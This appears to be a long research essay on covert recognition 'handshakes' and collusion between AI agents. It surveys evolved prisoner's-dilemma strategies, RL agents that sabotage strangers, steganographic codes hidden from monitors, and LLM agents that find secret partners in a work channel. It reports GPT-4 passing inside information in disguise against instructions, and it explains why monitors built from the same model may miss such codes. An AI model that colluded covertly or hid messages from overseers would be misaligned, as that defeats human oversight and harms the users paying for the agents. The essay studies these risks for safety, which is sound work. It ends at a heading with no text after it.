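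An overseer could easily make this mistake if the sales agent uses an odd phrase just before it quotes a high price. The phrase might be a signal to the purchasing agent, or just a by-product of how the sales agent works. To find out, the overseer would have to change the phrase and see whether the purchasing agent's response changes. Deleting messages is a less reliable test, because a network can fail on unfamiliar input even when the missing messages contained nothing useful. Averages can also hide a signal's effect. If the best response to a message depends on the payoffs, a listener may choose each action equally often after every message, and the effect will show up only in comparisons between otherwise identical situations.

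In Cao and colleagues' study, the classifier shows only that prosocial agents signalled. Their higher joint score when they had the symbols is the evidence that they also listened.

### Conventions in populations of language models

Language models can form a convention without any further training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances* (2025), had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents both picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters but not the fact that it belonged to a population.

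With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed on a letter about as quickly. The agents behaved much like the people in signalling experiments, but abandoned a failed choice sooner. When the researchers tested Llama 3.1 with a choice of two letters, an agent repeated a successful first choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failed one 97.3% of the time.

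The letters were not interchangeable, unlike the colours of balls in an urn. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter, M's share had risen to 56%, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45%. Small differences like this accumulated until most populations settled on the same letter. A convention between copies of one model may therefore be easier to predict than the urn model suggests, and copies that have never met might arrive at the same one.

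Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few stubborn agents could overturn an established letter by always using another. The share of stubborn agents needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Overturning a letter that the model favoured took more of them, while populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any. Someone who controlled a few agents might be able to steer a population's convention, but the range is so wide that it is hard to say how many would be enough for a newer model.

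These agents had no reason to cheat or to exclude anyone, so they formed a convention but not a handshake.

### Private vocabularies

Two studies asked models to invent codes. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) prompted a sender to build consistent codes for objects out of a few permitted letters, and a receiver to work out the codes from past rounds. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with similar designs and training can independently develop covert protocols that outsiders struggle to interpret. Both studies relied on instructions, so they show that models can invent codes on request, but not whether training would produce codes without such instructions.

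Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied training itself, though with one model at a time. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers, so nothing pushed the models to keep their written reasoning readable. They trained each model five times, changing only the random seed. To test readability, they showed part of one run's reasoning, without the question, to the models from the other four runs and asked them to guess that run's answer.

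The Llama and Gemma runs understood one another less well than runs of the same models that had learned by imitating worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run's language had drifted in its own direction. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for drift, because runs that had all imitated the same solutions would naturally understand one another. The Qwen runs understood one another better after reinforcement learning. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered, so it had less need to develop new ways of reasoning.

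This kind of drift would make a model's output harder for an overseer to read, but it does not give two models a common code. In the Llama and Gemma runs, there was no partner to understand the output and no reward for making it understandable. Training language models together could supply both, as it did for Foerster's prisoners, and people might not be able to follow the resulting code.

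## Have trained agents developed handshakes nobody programmed?

Handshakes that nobody programmed have emerged in small programs evolved to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in neural networks trained on cooperative games. In both cases, the training favoured agents that did well with their own kind while strangers did badly, so it matters how common such training is.

### Programs evolved for the prisoner's dilemma

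*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) compared 164 strategies from an open-source library by setting every pair against each other in the Moran process, a model of evolution in a population of fixed size. For example, in a population of 14 players with two strategies, each player plays a match against every other player. The process then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its points, and removes another at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left.

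A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over in this way. If two strategies are equally good, each one's fixation probability equals its starting share of the population. In a population of 14, that is 1 in 14 for a strategy with one player and 13 in 14, or about 0.93, for a strategy with 13 players.

Most of the 164 strategies already existed, but the researchers trained three new ones for this study, TF1, TF2 and TF3. Each is a finite-state machine, a table that gives the next move and next state for each combination of current state and opponent's last move. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a set of machines, kept the best and repeated this for fewer than 50 generations. To score a machine, the researchers filled half a population with copies of it and the other half with copies of an opponent. They ran the Moran process until one strategy had taken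 over, and averaged the machine's fixation probability over 150 opponents. The populations had 12 players for TF1 and 10 for TF2.

TF1 and TF2 both evolved handshakes, although no part of either machine was designed to recognise opponents. TF1 opens every match by cooperating twice and then defecting (CCD). If the opponent does the same, TF1 cooperates from then on, but answers any later defection with its own. Only one other strategy in the study got TF1 to cooperate, and that took about 20 rounds. TF2 opens with CD, and two copies of it play CDD before they settle into cooperation. It also cooperates with two older strategies that have a similar opening, and defects against nearly all others.

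The signal lowers scores only slightly. In a 200-round match with the usual payoffs, two copies of TF1 score 3 points each in every round except the third, when both defect and score 1. Each finishes with 199 × 3 + 1 = 598 points, compared with 600 for two players that always cooperate. Two copies of TF2 get 596 each.

Knight and colleagues point out that a handshake needs at least one defection, as Southampton's code words did. Each extra defection loses points, and some strategies punish a first-round defection especially harshly, so CD and CCD are about the best openings available. Human designers had already arrived at CD for the Collective Strategy, which cooperates with anyone who matches its opening until they defect, and then defects for the rest of the match. When the researchers deliberately tried to evolve a similar strategy, one result was a player that opened with DC.

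### Hard to invade, slow to spread

The handshake strategies were the hardest to displace in populations of 14 players. The table shows how often each strategy survived when it started with 13 players against one invader, and how it ranked among the 164 strategies at resisting invasion and at invading.

| | Chance of resisting an invader | Rank as resister | Rank as invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 0.998 | 1 | 23 |
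| TF1 | 0.997 | 2 | 46 |
| TF2 | 0.995 | 3 | 30 |
| TF3 (no handshake) | 0.959 | 13 | 16 |

A match between TF1 and tit-for-tat helps explain both rankings. Tit-for-tat cooperates for the first three rounds, fails the test and then copies TF1's defections. TF1 ends with 208 points and tit-for-tat with 203. In a population of 13 TF1 players and one tit-for-tat player, each TF1 player averages 568 points a match because it mostly meets copies of itself, while the tit-for-tat player averages 203. In a population of 13 tit-for-tat players and one TF1 player, the TF1 player averages 208 and each tit-for-tat player averages 569.

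Robson's mutants could invade a population of defectors because they had no cooperation to lose there. Many strategies in the library cooperate until provoked, so a lone TF1 player gives up hundreds of points by provoking them.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a tournament of 176 strategies, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. TF1 typically outscored its opponent in 136 of its 175 matches, yet neither TF1 nor TF2 finished in the top 15 for total points. Programs trained to maximise total points took the first eleven places, and the best of them never defected first.

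TF1 would probably be less resistant to opponents that could learn. The strategies in the study were fixed and the Moran process had no mutation, so no strategy that imitated the CCD handshake could arise. TF1's retaliation would deter only imitators that defected early in the match.

### How much did the objective matter?

Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training objective. Their main evidence is a 16-state machine, the same size as TF1 and TF2, trained to maximise its total points. It was the best invader in populations of 14, and neither it nor the other machines trained that way appeared to use a handshake.

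In a population of six TF1 players and six tit-for-tat players, the half-and-half mix that TF1 trained in, the TF1 players average 385 points a match and the tit-for-tat players about 383. If TF1 had cooperated, everyone would have scored 600 and each side would have had an even chance of taking over. By refusing to cooperate, TF1 loses more than a third of its points but slightly raises its chance of taking over, because the Moran process depends only on relative scores. TF1 gains far more against strategies that keep cooperating while it exploits them.

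However, the two kinds of training differed in opponents as well as in objective. The programs trained for total points played only against other strategies, whereas half the population in TF1's training were copies of TF1. A program that never meets a copy of itself has no copy to recognise, so these results cannot separate the effect of competing against rivals from the effect of training alongside copies.

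The objective alone was also not enough to produce a handshake. Strategies trained on it with only one round of memory could not remember a three-move opening, and they usually became Grudger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good.

TF3 had the same objective and more memory, but evolved no handshake. It cooperates with anyone who cooperates, and tolerates a few defections before it stops cooperating with an opponent. Its training differed from TF1's in three ways: the population had 8 players, the machine had 8 states, and 1% of moves came out wrong. Because all three changed together, we can't be certain which one mattered. The number of states is an unlikely cause, since five are enough to play CCD, check the reply and respond to it.

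Noise is more plausible, and Knight and colleagues suggest that it could make handshakes brittle. Two players would usually complete the opening, since they get through three moves each without an error 94% of the time. But they would then make about four mistakes between them in the remaining 197 rounds, and a machine that defected after each one could lose the cooperation it had just set up. TF3's tolerance suits those conditions. Southampton's programs, which people had designed to handle noise, coped with much more of it.

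### Agents that learned to sabotage strangers

The evidence from deep reinforcement learning comes from research on getting agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people. Agents trained only in self-play tend to fail at this, so researchers train them with a varied set of partners. It is surprisingly hard to reward variety when creating these partners, because two agents that take different routes around a kitchen may behave differently at every step and still have the same plan.

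Charakorn et al. (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, therefore measured difference by how badly agents did together. Their method, LIPO, gives each agent the score

self-play score − λ × (highest cross-play score with any other agent in the set),

where λ sets how much incompatibility counts. An agent with a truly new plan should do well with itself and poorly with the others.

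An agent trained to play differently from an existing agent can also score well by sabotaging their games together. Suppose the new agent's total is its self-play score minus λ times its cross-play score with the existing agent, λ is 0.5, and the existing agent scores 10 with itself. A new agent with a different plan might score 10 in self-play and 4 in cross-play, for a total of 8. Another could copy the old plan, add a signal that reduces its self-play score to 9.9, and ruin the game for any partner that fails to return the signal. Its cross-play score is 0, so its total is 9.9. Training therefore favors the second agent, although it has found no new way to play.

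*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls this problem a handshake and illustrates it with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup. One cook puts a plate down in an odd place. A partner of its own kind picks the plate up, while any other partner keeps fetching onions. If the first cook sees the plate has not moved, it sabotages the game, perhaps just by standing still. The plate's position records how the partner responded, so the handshake works even for an agent with no memory.

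Sarkar and colleagues measured sabotage in a simpler game, Balance Beam. Two players start at random places on a line of five positions. On each of two turns, both must move one or two positions left or right at the same time. They gain a point each time they land on the same position and lose a little when they land apart, so a perfect score is 2. If either steps off the line, the game ends with a penalty. The researchers first trained one agent in self-play, and it got the perfect score. They then trained a second agent to do well with itself and badly with the first. In 16% of games between the two agents, a player stepped off the line.

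### How mixed-play removes the incentive

Sabotage pays only if an agent can tell which partner it has. Sarkar and colleagues tried to make that information unreliable with a third kind of training game, which they call mixed-play. Each game runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random moment in the game.
2. Until that moment, it chooses each player's action at random from either the new agent or an existing one. It discards the rewards from this part.
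3. From that moment on, the new agent plays both sides, and it trains to maximise the rewards that follow.

In the Overcooked example, the new agent can no longer conclude from an untouched plate that its partner is a stranger, because the mixed opening may have left the plate there and the new agent may be about to take over both cooks. In that case, it would lose points by sabotaging the game. The full method, CoMeDi, adds the mixed-play reward to the objective with a weight β. It trains agents one at a time and freezes the earlier ones, whereas LIPO trains the whole set together.

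The table shows what happened in Balance Beam as β increased.

| β | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Even a small amount of mixed-play stopped players from stepping off. With the amount set to 0.5, the second agent played perfectly with itself and still differed from the first. At 1, it partly returned to the first agent's way of playing.

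The 16% is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because the researchers give no matching figure for self-play. If the agent had stepped off on the second move in 16% of its self-play games and otherwise played perfectly, it would have averaged 1.68, which is higher than the 1.616 it scored. Some of the falls could therefore have been bad play rather than sabotage. But the agent could also have sabotaged games in less obvious ways that the 16% doesn't count.

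A test with people suggests that removing handshakes helped in practice. Sarkar and colleagues trained two assistants for Overcooked, one on a set of eight agents trained with mixed-play and the other on a set of eight trained without it. In one kitchen, 25 people served an average of 3.68 dishes with the first assistant and 2.48 with the second.

A known gap in mixed-play is its assumption that repeating the signal reduces the agents' reward. If it doesn't, the agents can exchange new signals at every step to keep identifying their partner. Agents that communicate in text are close to this situation, since an extra word or an unusual phrase barely reduces their reward. By contrast, players that cannot see each other's actions cannot form a handshake, and Sarkar and colleagues left mixed-play out of a game of that kind.

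### Sabotage in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi provides clearer evidence that agents recognise their own kind. Two players work together to build five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points. Each sees only the other's cards and relies on a limited supply of hints to learn about their own. Playing a wrong card loses the team one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of zero.

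In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) trained agents to differ from each of four existing ones. In their baseline, a simpler version of LIPO, an agent played three-quarters of its training games with itself and the rest with the existing agent and the rewards reversed. The resulting agents averaged almost 24 points with themselves and almost none with the existing agent.

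To see whether this was deliberate, the researchers counted how often players played cards they already knew to be unplayable. The baseline agents played between 1.1 and 2.4 such cards per game with the existing agent, while an ordinary agent playing with itself averages about 0.06. The 1.1 figure is probably an underestimate, because the agents in that group often played cards they knew nothing about, which this measure does not count as sabotage.

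The baseline agents also sabotaged partners that had played no part in their training, at an average of 1.6 cards per game. They had learned to recognise themselves and sabotage everyone else. If they had learned to spot one particular opponent, they would have treated the others normally. Repeating the same training produced agents that mostly failed with one another too, with average scores between 0.6 and 6.2 points depending on the existing agent. These agents had the same strategy but no common signal, like two Southampton teams with different code words.

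Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, prevents the agent from recognizing its partner by reinterpreting the game so far. After each move, it picks a partner at random, either the agent itself or the existing one. It then invents hidden cards that would fit the game so far if that partner had been playing, and works out what would happen next. The rewards are normal for one partner and reversed for the other. Because the same visible history can lead to either, the agent cannot use it to decide when to sabotage. Its rate of sabotage fell to between 0.05 and 0.1 cards per game.

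ADVERSITY needs a lot of computing power and a game with hidden information. In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden information to reinterpret. Sarkar and colleagues add that some situations in Overcooked arise only when an agent plays with a stranger, and no reinterpretation could make them look like self-play.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since found sabotage with both LIPO and CoMeDi. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) used a game in which two agents had to meet at any one of four places. They added a boundary that ended the game if an agent crossed it, and trained eight agents with each method. In cross-play, agents trained with LIPO ended an average of 59% of games by crossing the boundary, compared with 9% for agents trained with CoMeDi.

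The LIPO figure may partly reflect incompetence, because those agents averaged only 2.12 points in self-play, compared with 30.67 for CoMeDi's. CoMeDi's average covers agents that behaved very differently. The first six never crossed the boundary, but the seventh did so in 17.5% of cross-play games and the eighth in 57%. Perhaps the later agents had run out of real alternatives, since there were only four places to meet. Loo and colleagues reduced the average to about 1% by using a simulator that let them start self-play from any situation that had come up in cross-play.

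Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, are more pessimistic about mixed-play. In a small Overcooked kitchen, their CoMeDi agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. When paired with strangers, the agents blocked the plate dispenser so that their partners could not finish any dishes. They can hardly have done this in self-play and still scored 220, so something about the partner's behaviour must have changed theirs. The researchers' own method requires each agent's behaviour to be the best reply to at least one possible partner, which rules out pointless harm. It scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play, so agents could do well in this kitchen without failing with strangers.

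That result raises a doubt about Loo and colleagues' method. In the same kitchen layout, a version of the method that learns its own simulator produced agents that served about 10 dishes when paired with copies of themselves and 0.4 when paired with each other. At least some of this gap may come from sabotage, though Loo and colleagues treat such gaps as a sign of diversity.

Lauffer and colleagues also show that agents can harm strangers without recognising them. Two players each choose once, at the same time, and both receive the same payoff, shown in the table.

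| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

One pair can settle on A and C, and another on B and E. Both pairs score 1, and mixed pairs score 0. If the first pair switches from C to D, its own score falls only to 0.9, but a stranger who plays B against D gets −1. D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so the only reason to choose it is that training rewards low cross-play scores. Neither player has seen the other act, so there is no signal to hide and mixed-play cannot help.

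An agent can also fail with strangers without any sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues searched for a sensible partner that would do badly with an agent trained in ordinary self-play. They found one that moved around the kitchen anticlockwise, while the agent played as if everyone would go clockwise. They kept blocking each other, and the score fell from 240 to 4.6. LeRoy and Kolb (2025) use "arbitrary handshake" for habits that agents pick up from their training partners in self-play, and the clockwise habit could be one. But the clockwise agent was not testing its partner, and it gained nothing from the failure.

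### Which training set-ups reward discrimination?

The objectives of LIPO and TF1 both gave an agent credit when strangers did badly, which ordinary self-play does not do. According to LeRoy and Kolb, agents are commonly trained with teammates of the same kind, often with a shared network. As Foerster's prisoners showed, sharing a network makes it easier to develop a code, but a shared reward gives the agents no reason to use that code against outsiders.

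Competition between vendors could encourage handshakes. A vendor might sell both purchasing agents and sales agents, and keep whichever version gains the most ground on its rivals. Its agents would often trade with one another, as TF1's copies did. A sales agent that recognised the vendor's own purchasing agents and gave everyone else worse terms could widen the vendor's lead, even if it lost some sales for the company using it, which would be paying for the agent without having been told about the handshake. If every agent openly stated who made it, no secret signal would be needed, and the favouritism would be easier to spot.

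Rewarding agents only for their own results removes this incentive, but it might not prevent handshakes in every setting. In long matches, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation without a handshake, which helps explain why the programs trained for total points did so well by never defecting first. But agents that meet only once still have a reason to recognise one another, according to Robson's argument. Researchers could test this by training agents purely for their own points in one-off games, with copies of themselves and defectors as partners.

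## Can the signal be hidden in ordinary text?

Foerster's prisoners had to develop a code, but nobody was trying to catch them using it. In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published a harder version, the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and a warden reads every letter between them. Encryption doesn't help, because the warden won't deliver a letter he can't read. Their letters have to convey the plan while looking innocent. Two language models would face the same problem in exchanging something that a monitor would block.

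Whether a message has hidden content depends on the reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares two readers of equal ability, only one of whom knows the code. The message has hidden content if it helps the reader who knows the code make better decisions than the other.

A handshake needs much less hidden content than an escape plan, because a few bits make accidental matches rare. A stranger would match a ten-bit code word by chance only one time in 1,024. Agents could spread those bits over several messages. If training had already taught them what to do once they recognised each other, they would not have to send a plan.

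However, both sides must already share the code. Simmons's prisoners could have agreed on one before their arrest, but agents that use a handshake to recognise strangers may never have been in contact, and any open discussion of a code would be visible to the monitor.

### What GPT-4 could do

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the prisoners' problem as a threat model for language-model agents. The agents exchange messages while a monitor watches. The weakest monitor only reads the messages. Stronger monitors can also inspect the agents' internal states or rewrite messages before delivery.

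Each agent earns points for doing its job and loses points if the monitor catches it colluding. Suppose honest work earns 10 points, collusion earns 15, and getting caught subtracts 8. Open collusion then earns 7, less than honest work, but secret collusion earns 15. Training for a high score therefore favours secrecy, whether or not the agents have anything like an intention to deceive.

To collude secretly, the agents must settle on the same code without discussing it. A code here is a set of hidden messages and a way of writing and reading them. Motwani and colleagues describe two ways the agents could do this. They may have shared knowledge that already singles out one code, or each may pick the code it expects the other to find most obvious. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point, or Schelling point.

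The researchers tested the second route with pairs of GPT-4 copies. The copies agreed on a simple scheme about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16% of the time. Copies choosing independently would agree about 56% of the time if each picked the same favourite three-quarters of the time and scattered its other choices. For the complex scheme, the 16% rate would correspond to each copy picking the favourite about 40% of the time.

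In a test of the whole process, one model hid a message, another tried to read it, and an overseer model looked for anything suspicious. GPT-4 got the message through unnoticed about 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

The researchers also staged an insider trading case in which GPT-4 gave a user investment advice and held inside information it was told not to share. GPT-4 refused to reveal the information until the researchers supplied knowledge that it and the user both had but the monitor apparently lacked. It then passed the information on in disguise. The case shows that GPT-4 would use a code against instructions, but the researchers had given it what it needed to make one. They concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the models of that time.

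### Rewards that favour hiding

In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Yohan Mathew and colleagues found that training can produce simple hidden signals that nobody asked for. These can emerge from a misspecified reward, which rewards agents for a result and penalises only the misconduct that a monitor notices. Motwani and colleagues' model has the same incentive.

Mathew and colleagues used two training methods. One was reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) says the other left the weights unchanged. Separate learner models studied batches of labelled examples and used them to rewrite the agents' instructions. The hidden signals could survive paraphrasing if the agents had trained against a paraphraser.

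The second method helped the agents a good deal. The learners could develop a code for them from examples with the right answers, so the agents did not have to work one out from their own exchanges.

### Codes learned in use

Dineen and colleagues removed that help. In their main experiment, one agent worked for a security company and knew which of four connections was malicious, but had instructions to keep this confidential. Each round, it wrote a summary of a public report that never changed. The other agent worked for a customer, read the summary and chose a connection to block. Both then learned whether the choice was right, and the first agent also saw which connection the other had blocked. The malicious connection changed at random from round to round. A monitor read each summary and had instructions to stop any that seemed to disclose which connection was malicious, openly or in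 code.

This is Lewis's signalling game with four states, except that the sender is told not to signal. The agents' weights and instructions stayed fixed, so the agents could learn only from their record of earlier rounds. The table shows how often the receiver, always OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly after 60 rounds with different senders. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a blocked summary counted as a failure.

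| Sender | Correct choices | Summaries the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

The receiver's choices depended on the wording of the summaries. When the researchers swapped in a summary that Sol had written for another connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 tests. Without its record of earlier rounds, the receiver chose correctly from the original summaries only 26.2% of the time. By Anwar and colleagues' measure, Sol's summaries raised its partner's accuracy about 74 percentage points above guessing, but raised the accuracy of an identical model without that record by only about one point.

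Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. Compatibility between sender and receiver could also matter, because Sol was the only receiver in this experiment. In a simpler version, where the sender picked one of four ready-made sentences, Sol could decode Claude Sonnet 5's messages well above chance, but Sonnet could not decode Sol's.

The 98.8% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 26%, because the tasks differed and Sol's pairs had 60 rounds of practice. But the experiment shows that agents can build a code through their own exchanges, with no supplied scheme or outside learner, while a monitor reads every message. The 2024 papers had left that question open. Three pairs built a code even when a paraphraser reworded every summary from the first round, although their final accuracy was lower, between 75% and 87.5%.

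The code was still private to two agents that had worked together for a long time. It did not tell either agent whom to cooperate with, and a new copy of the same model couldn't read it. Each summary had to convey only two bits, but that is enough for a handshake, since five summaries would make a ten-bit code word.

### Hiding a message and hiding a plan

Colluding agents might also want to plan in secret, which is harder than hiding a message. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares the two. In the messaging task, a model had to conceal a given list of values in an ordinary answer. In the reasoning task, it had to work out each value from the previous one and disguise the working as an answer to an unrelated question. A monitor rated how suspicious each answer looked, and a high rating reduced the model's reward.

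Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, learned hidden messaging almost perfectly within about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. But after 760 steps of training on hidden reasoning, it encoded only 69% of the values correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Training on worked examples was more effective, but the models that learned hidden reasoning this way still needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they needed for messaging, and several others never learned it in the time allowed.

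The exception was a puzzle whose ordinary answer involves many arbitrary choices. When GPT-5.5 disguised its working in that puzzle, it solved 92% of the hidden problems from instructions and examples alone. With no written working, it solved 46%, about the same as guessing.

Schulz and colleagues gave frontier models only prompts and examples, and used stronger training methods only on smaller or open models. They might not have found the same gap if they had trained the best models. Still, the results suggest that agents could recognise each other covertly well before they could plan covertly. If training had already taught the purchasing agent in the earlier example to accept higher prices from a partner, it would only need to recognise that partner covertly.

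The models in these tests also did not need to agree on a code. Even when a model invented its own scheme, the researchers gave a description of the scheme to the copy that had to read the result.

### Agreement is the bottleneck

A model can fail to read a hidden message because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't know what to look for. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They had three smaller models hide messages in 7,200 ordinary answers, then gave 158 of these texts to each model to read. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one.

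Gemini had written 153 of the 158 texts. Writer and reader had the same rule, but it didn't specify the whole scheme. Gemini filled in the rest in its own way when writing and nearly always did the same when reading. The researchers then told the other two models exactly how to extract the message from 72 of Gemini's texts. Claude's score rose from 5 to 57, so most of its trouble had been not knowing the scheme. GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 16 to 30 and seems to have lacked some of the skill too. Gemini may also be a better reader in general, which the comparison can't rule out because it included almost no texts by other models.

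Success rates such as GPT-4's 26% can therefore understate how often texts contain hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues found 168 texts in which a program could recover the hidden message but the model reading it had failed. An overseer who counted only successful exchanges would have concluded that these texts contained no hidden message. Success rates can also overstate how accurately a model decodes the text. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still gave the original message for 44 of them, perhaps because it corrected the altered version to a more likely word.

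Capable agents that have never been in contact now find it harder to settle on the same scheme than to carry one out. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that such agents often choose the same broad family of schemes but seldom exactly the same one. Schemes that differ even slightly usually fail. If a scheme has five details to settle and two agents independently match on each one 80% of the time, they match on all five only about a third of the time. Agents that meet repeatedly can correct their mismatches, as Sol's pairs did, but a handshake between strangers has to work at the first meeting.

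Shared training could remove this obstacle in two ways. First, copies of a model tend to have the same preferences. Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather, and the copies favoured the same matching. When a sender used that matching, a new receiver understood every message without any practice. This doesn't always work. With sentences about compass directions, the copies agreed completely when asked directly, but the receiver's accuracy was still well below perfect at the start of the game.

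The second way is to train the agents together, which could build a code into their weights. Every later copy would then have the code from the start, much as every Southampton program had its team's code word. Shared background knowledge, which is less specific than a full code, may also help. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the pairs of agents in *Secret Collusion* succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

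Models from different developers might come to share a code too. In subliminal learning, a model that trains on another model's output picks up some of its preferences, even when the output seems unrelated to them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two models need not share initial weights, training data or architecture, although early results had suggested that they had to start from the same initial weights. If a code could spread in the same way, a company might import one by training its model on a competitor's output, though these experiments did not test that.

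Some hidden messages may need no shared code. One reported case involves images instead of text. According to *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deciphered 44 of 50 images in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had hidden a message. The models had no shared key, and nobody had told Claude how to hide anything. But a monitor built on GPT-6 Astra could presumably have deciphered the same images.

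The same weakness affects any code that copies of a model choose because it seems obvious. An overseer can ask another copy which code it would choose and then look for it. This doesn't help against a code that two agents have developed together. The monitor in Dineen and colleagues' experiment was also a copy of Sol, and it approved all of Sol's final summaries. If joint training had built the code into the model, a monitor made from that model might recognise the handshake, but it might also respond as a partner and let the message through.

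## What have language-model agents done in tests and in use?

The agents in Dineen and colleagues' experiment knew from the start whom they were writing to. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find a partner in a busy work channel, where an agent may not know whether a partner exists and a colleague could report it for asking openly.

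### Finding a partner in a work channel

The researchers simulated a chat channel at a small software company, where three, five or seven copies of one model planned a payment system. Two of the agents had a hidden role. Their goal was to share secrets such as an access key, and they would get a private channel for it if they found each other. Their instructions did not identify the other agent and said only that anywhere from none to all of the others might share the role. The rest were ordinary colleagues, with instructions to work on the project and speak up about anything suspicious.

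In each round, every agent posted one public message and could update its private notes. Once per trial, an agent with the hidden role could name a partner or declare that there was none, and the choice was final. A trial succeeded if the two named each other within 15 rounds. If two of N agents each name another agent at random, they succeed with probability 1/(N − 1)². The table compares this probability with the results of 30 trials for each combination of model and channel size.

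| | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no guidance | 70% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with guidance | 93.3% | 56.7% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with guidance | 90% | 83.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, with guidance | 43.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |

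The guidance was to signal in ways that suited the task, so that a partner might notice but the agents could deny it. Without it, Claude and GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing. Claude's notes show that it often held back for fear of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for its partner to make the first move, which fails if both agents wait. With guidance, Claude reached 90%, so an overseer who tested it only without guidance would have underestimated its ability.

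Gemini's agents usually worked a theme into the technical discussion, often one close to their hidden objective, and watched for a colleague who took it up. In one trial with three agents, the pair needed five rounds to find each other. The third agent grew suspicious when one of the pair suggested drafting a document together, and it asked them to do so in the open channel. They did, and its suspicion faded, but by then they had named each other. No ordinary colleague accused anyone in any of the trials.

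Both agents in each pair were copies of one model with the same secret instructions, an advantage that unrelated agents might lack. Kaushik and colleagues did not pair models from different developers.

The agents also often identified a partner when they had none. In a control with three agents, only one had the hidden role, so the correct answer was that there was no partner. Gemini gave that answer in 14 of 30 trials without guidance and 18 of 30 with it. With guidance, Claude gave it in only 8 trials and GPT-5.1 in 6, and both often named an innocent colleague. Where partners are rare, an agent that makes this mistake would mostly approach colleagues who could report it.

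Kaushik and colleagues call a successful exchange a handshake. It includes a signal and its recognition, but the trials ended before any cooperation could follow. The pairs also improvised their cues, and nothing carried over to the next trial. Arbitrary number codes, which resemble Southampton's code words more closely, appeared in a third of the Gemini notes that the researchers sampled from the guided trials, but in none of the 180 sets of notes from the unguided trials.

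### What the monitors caught

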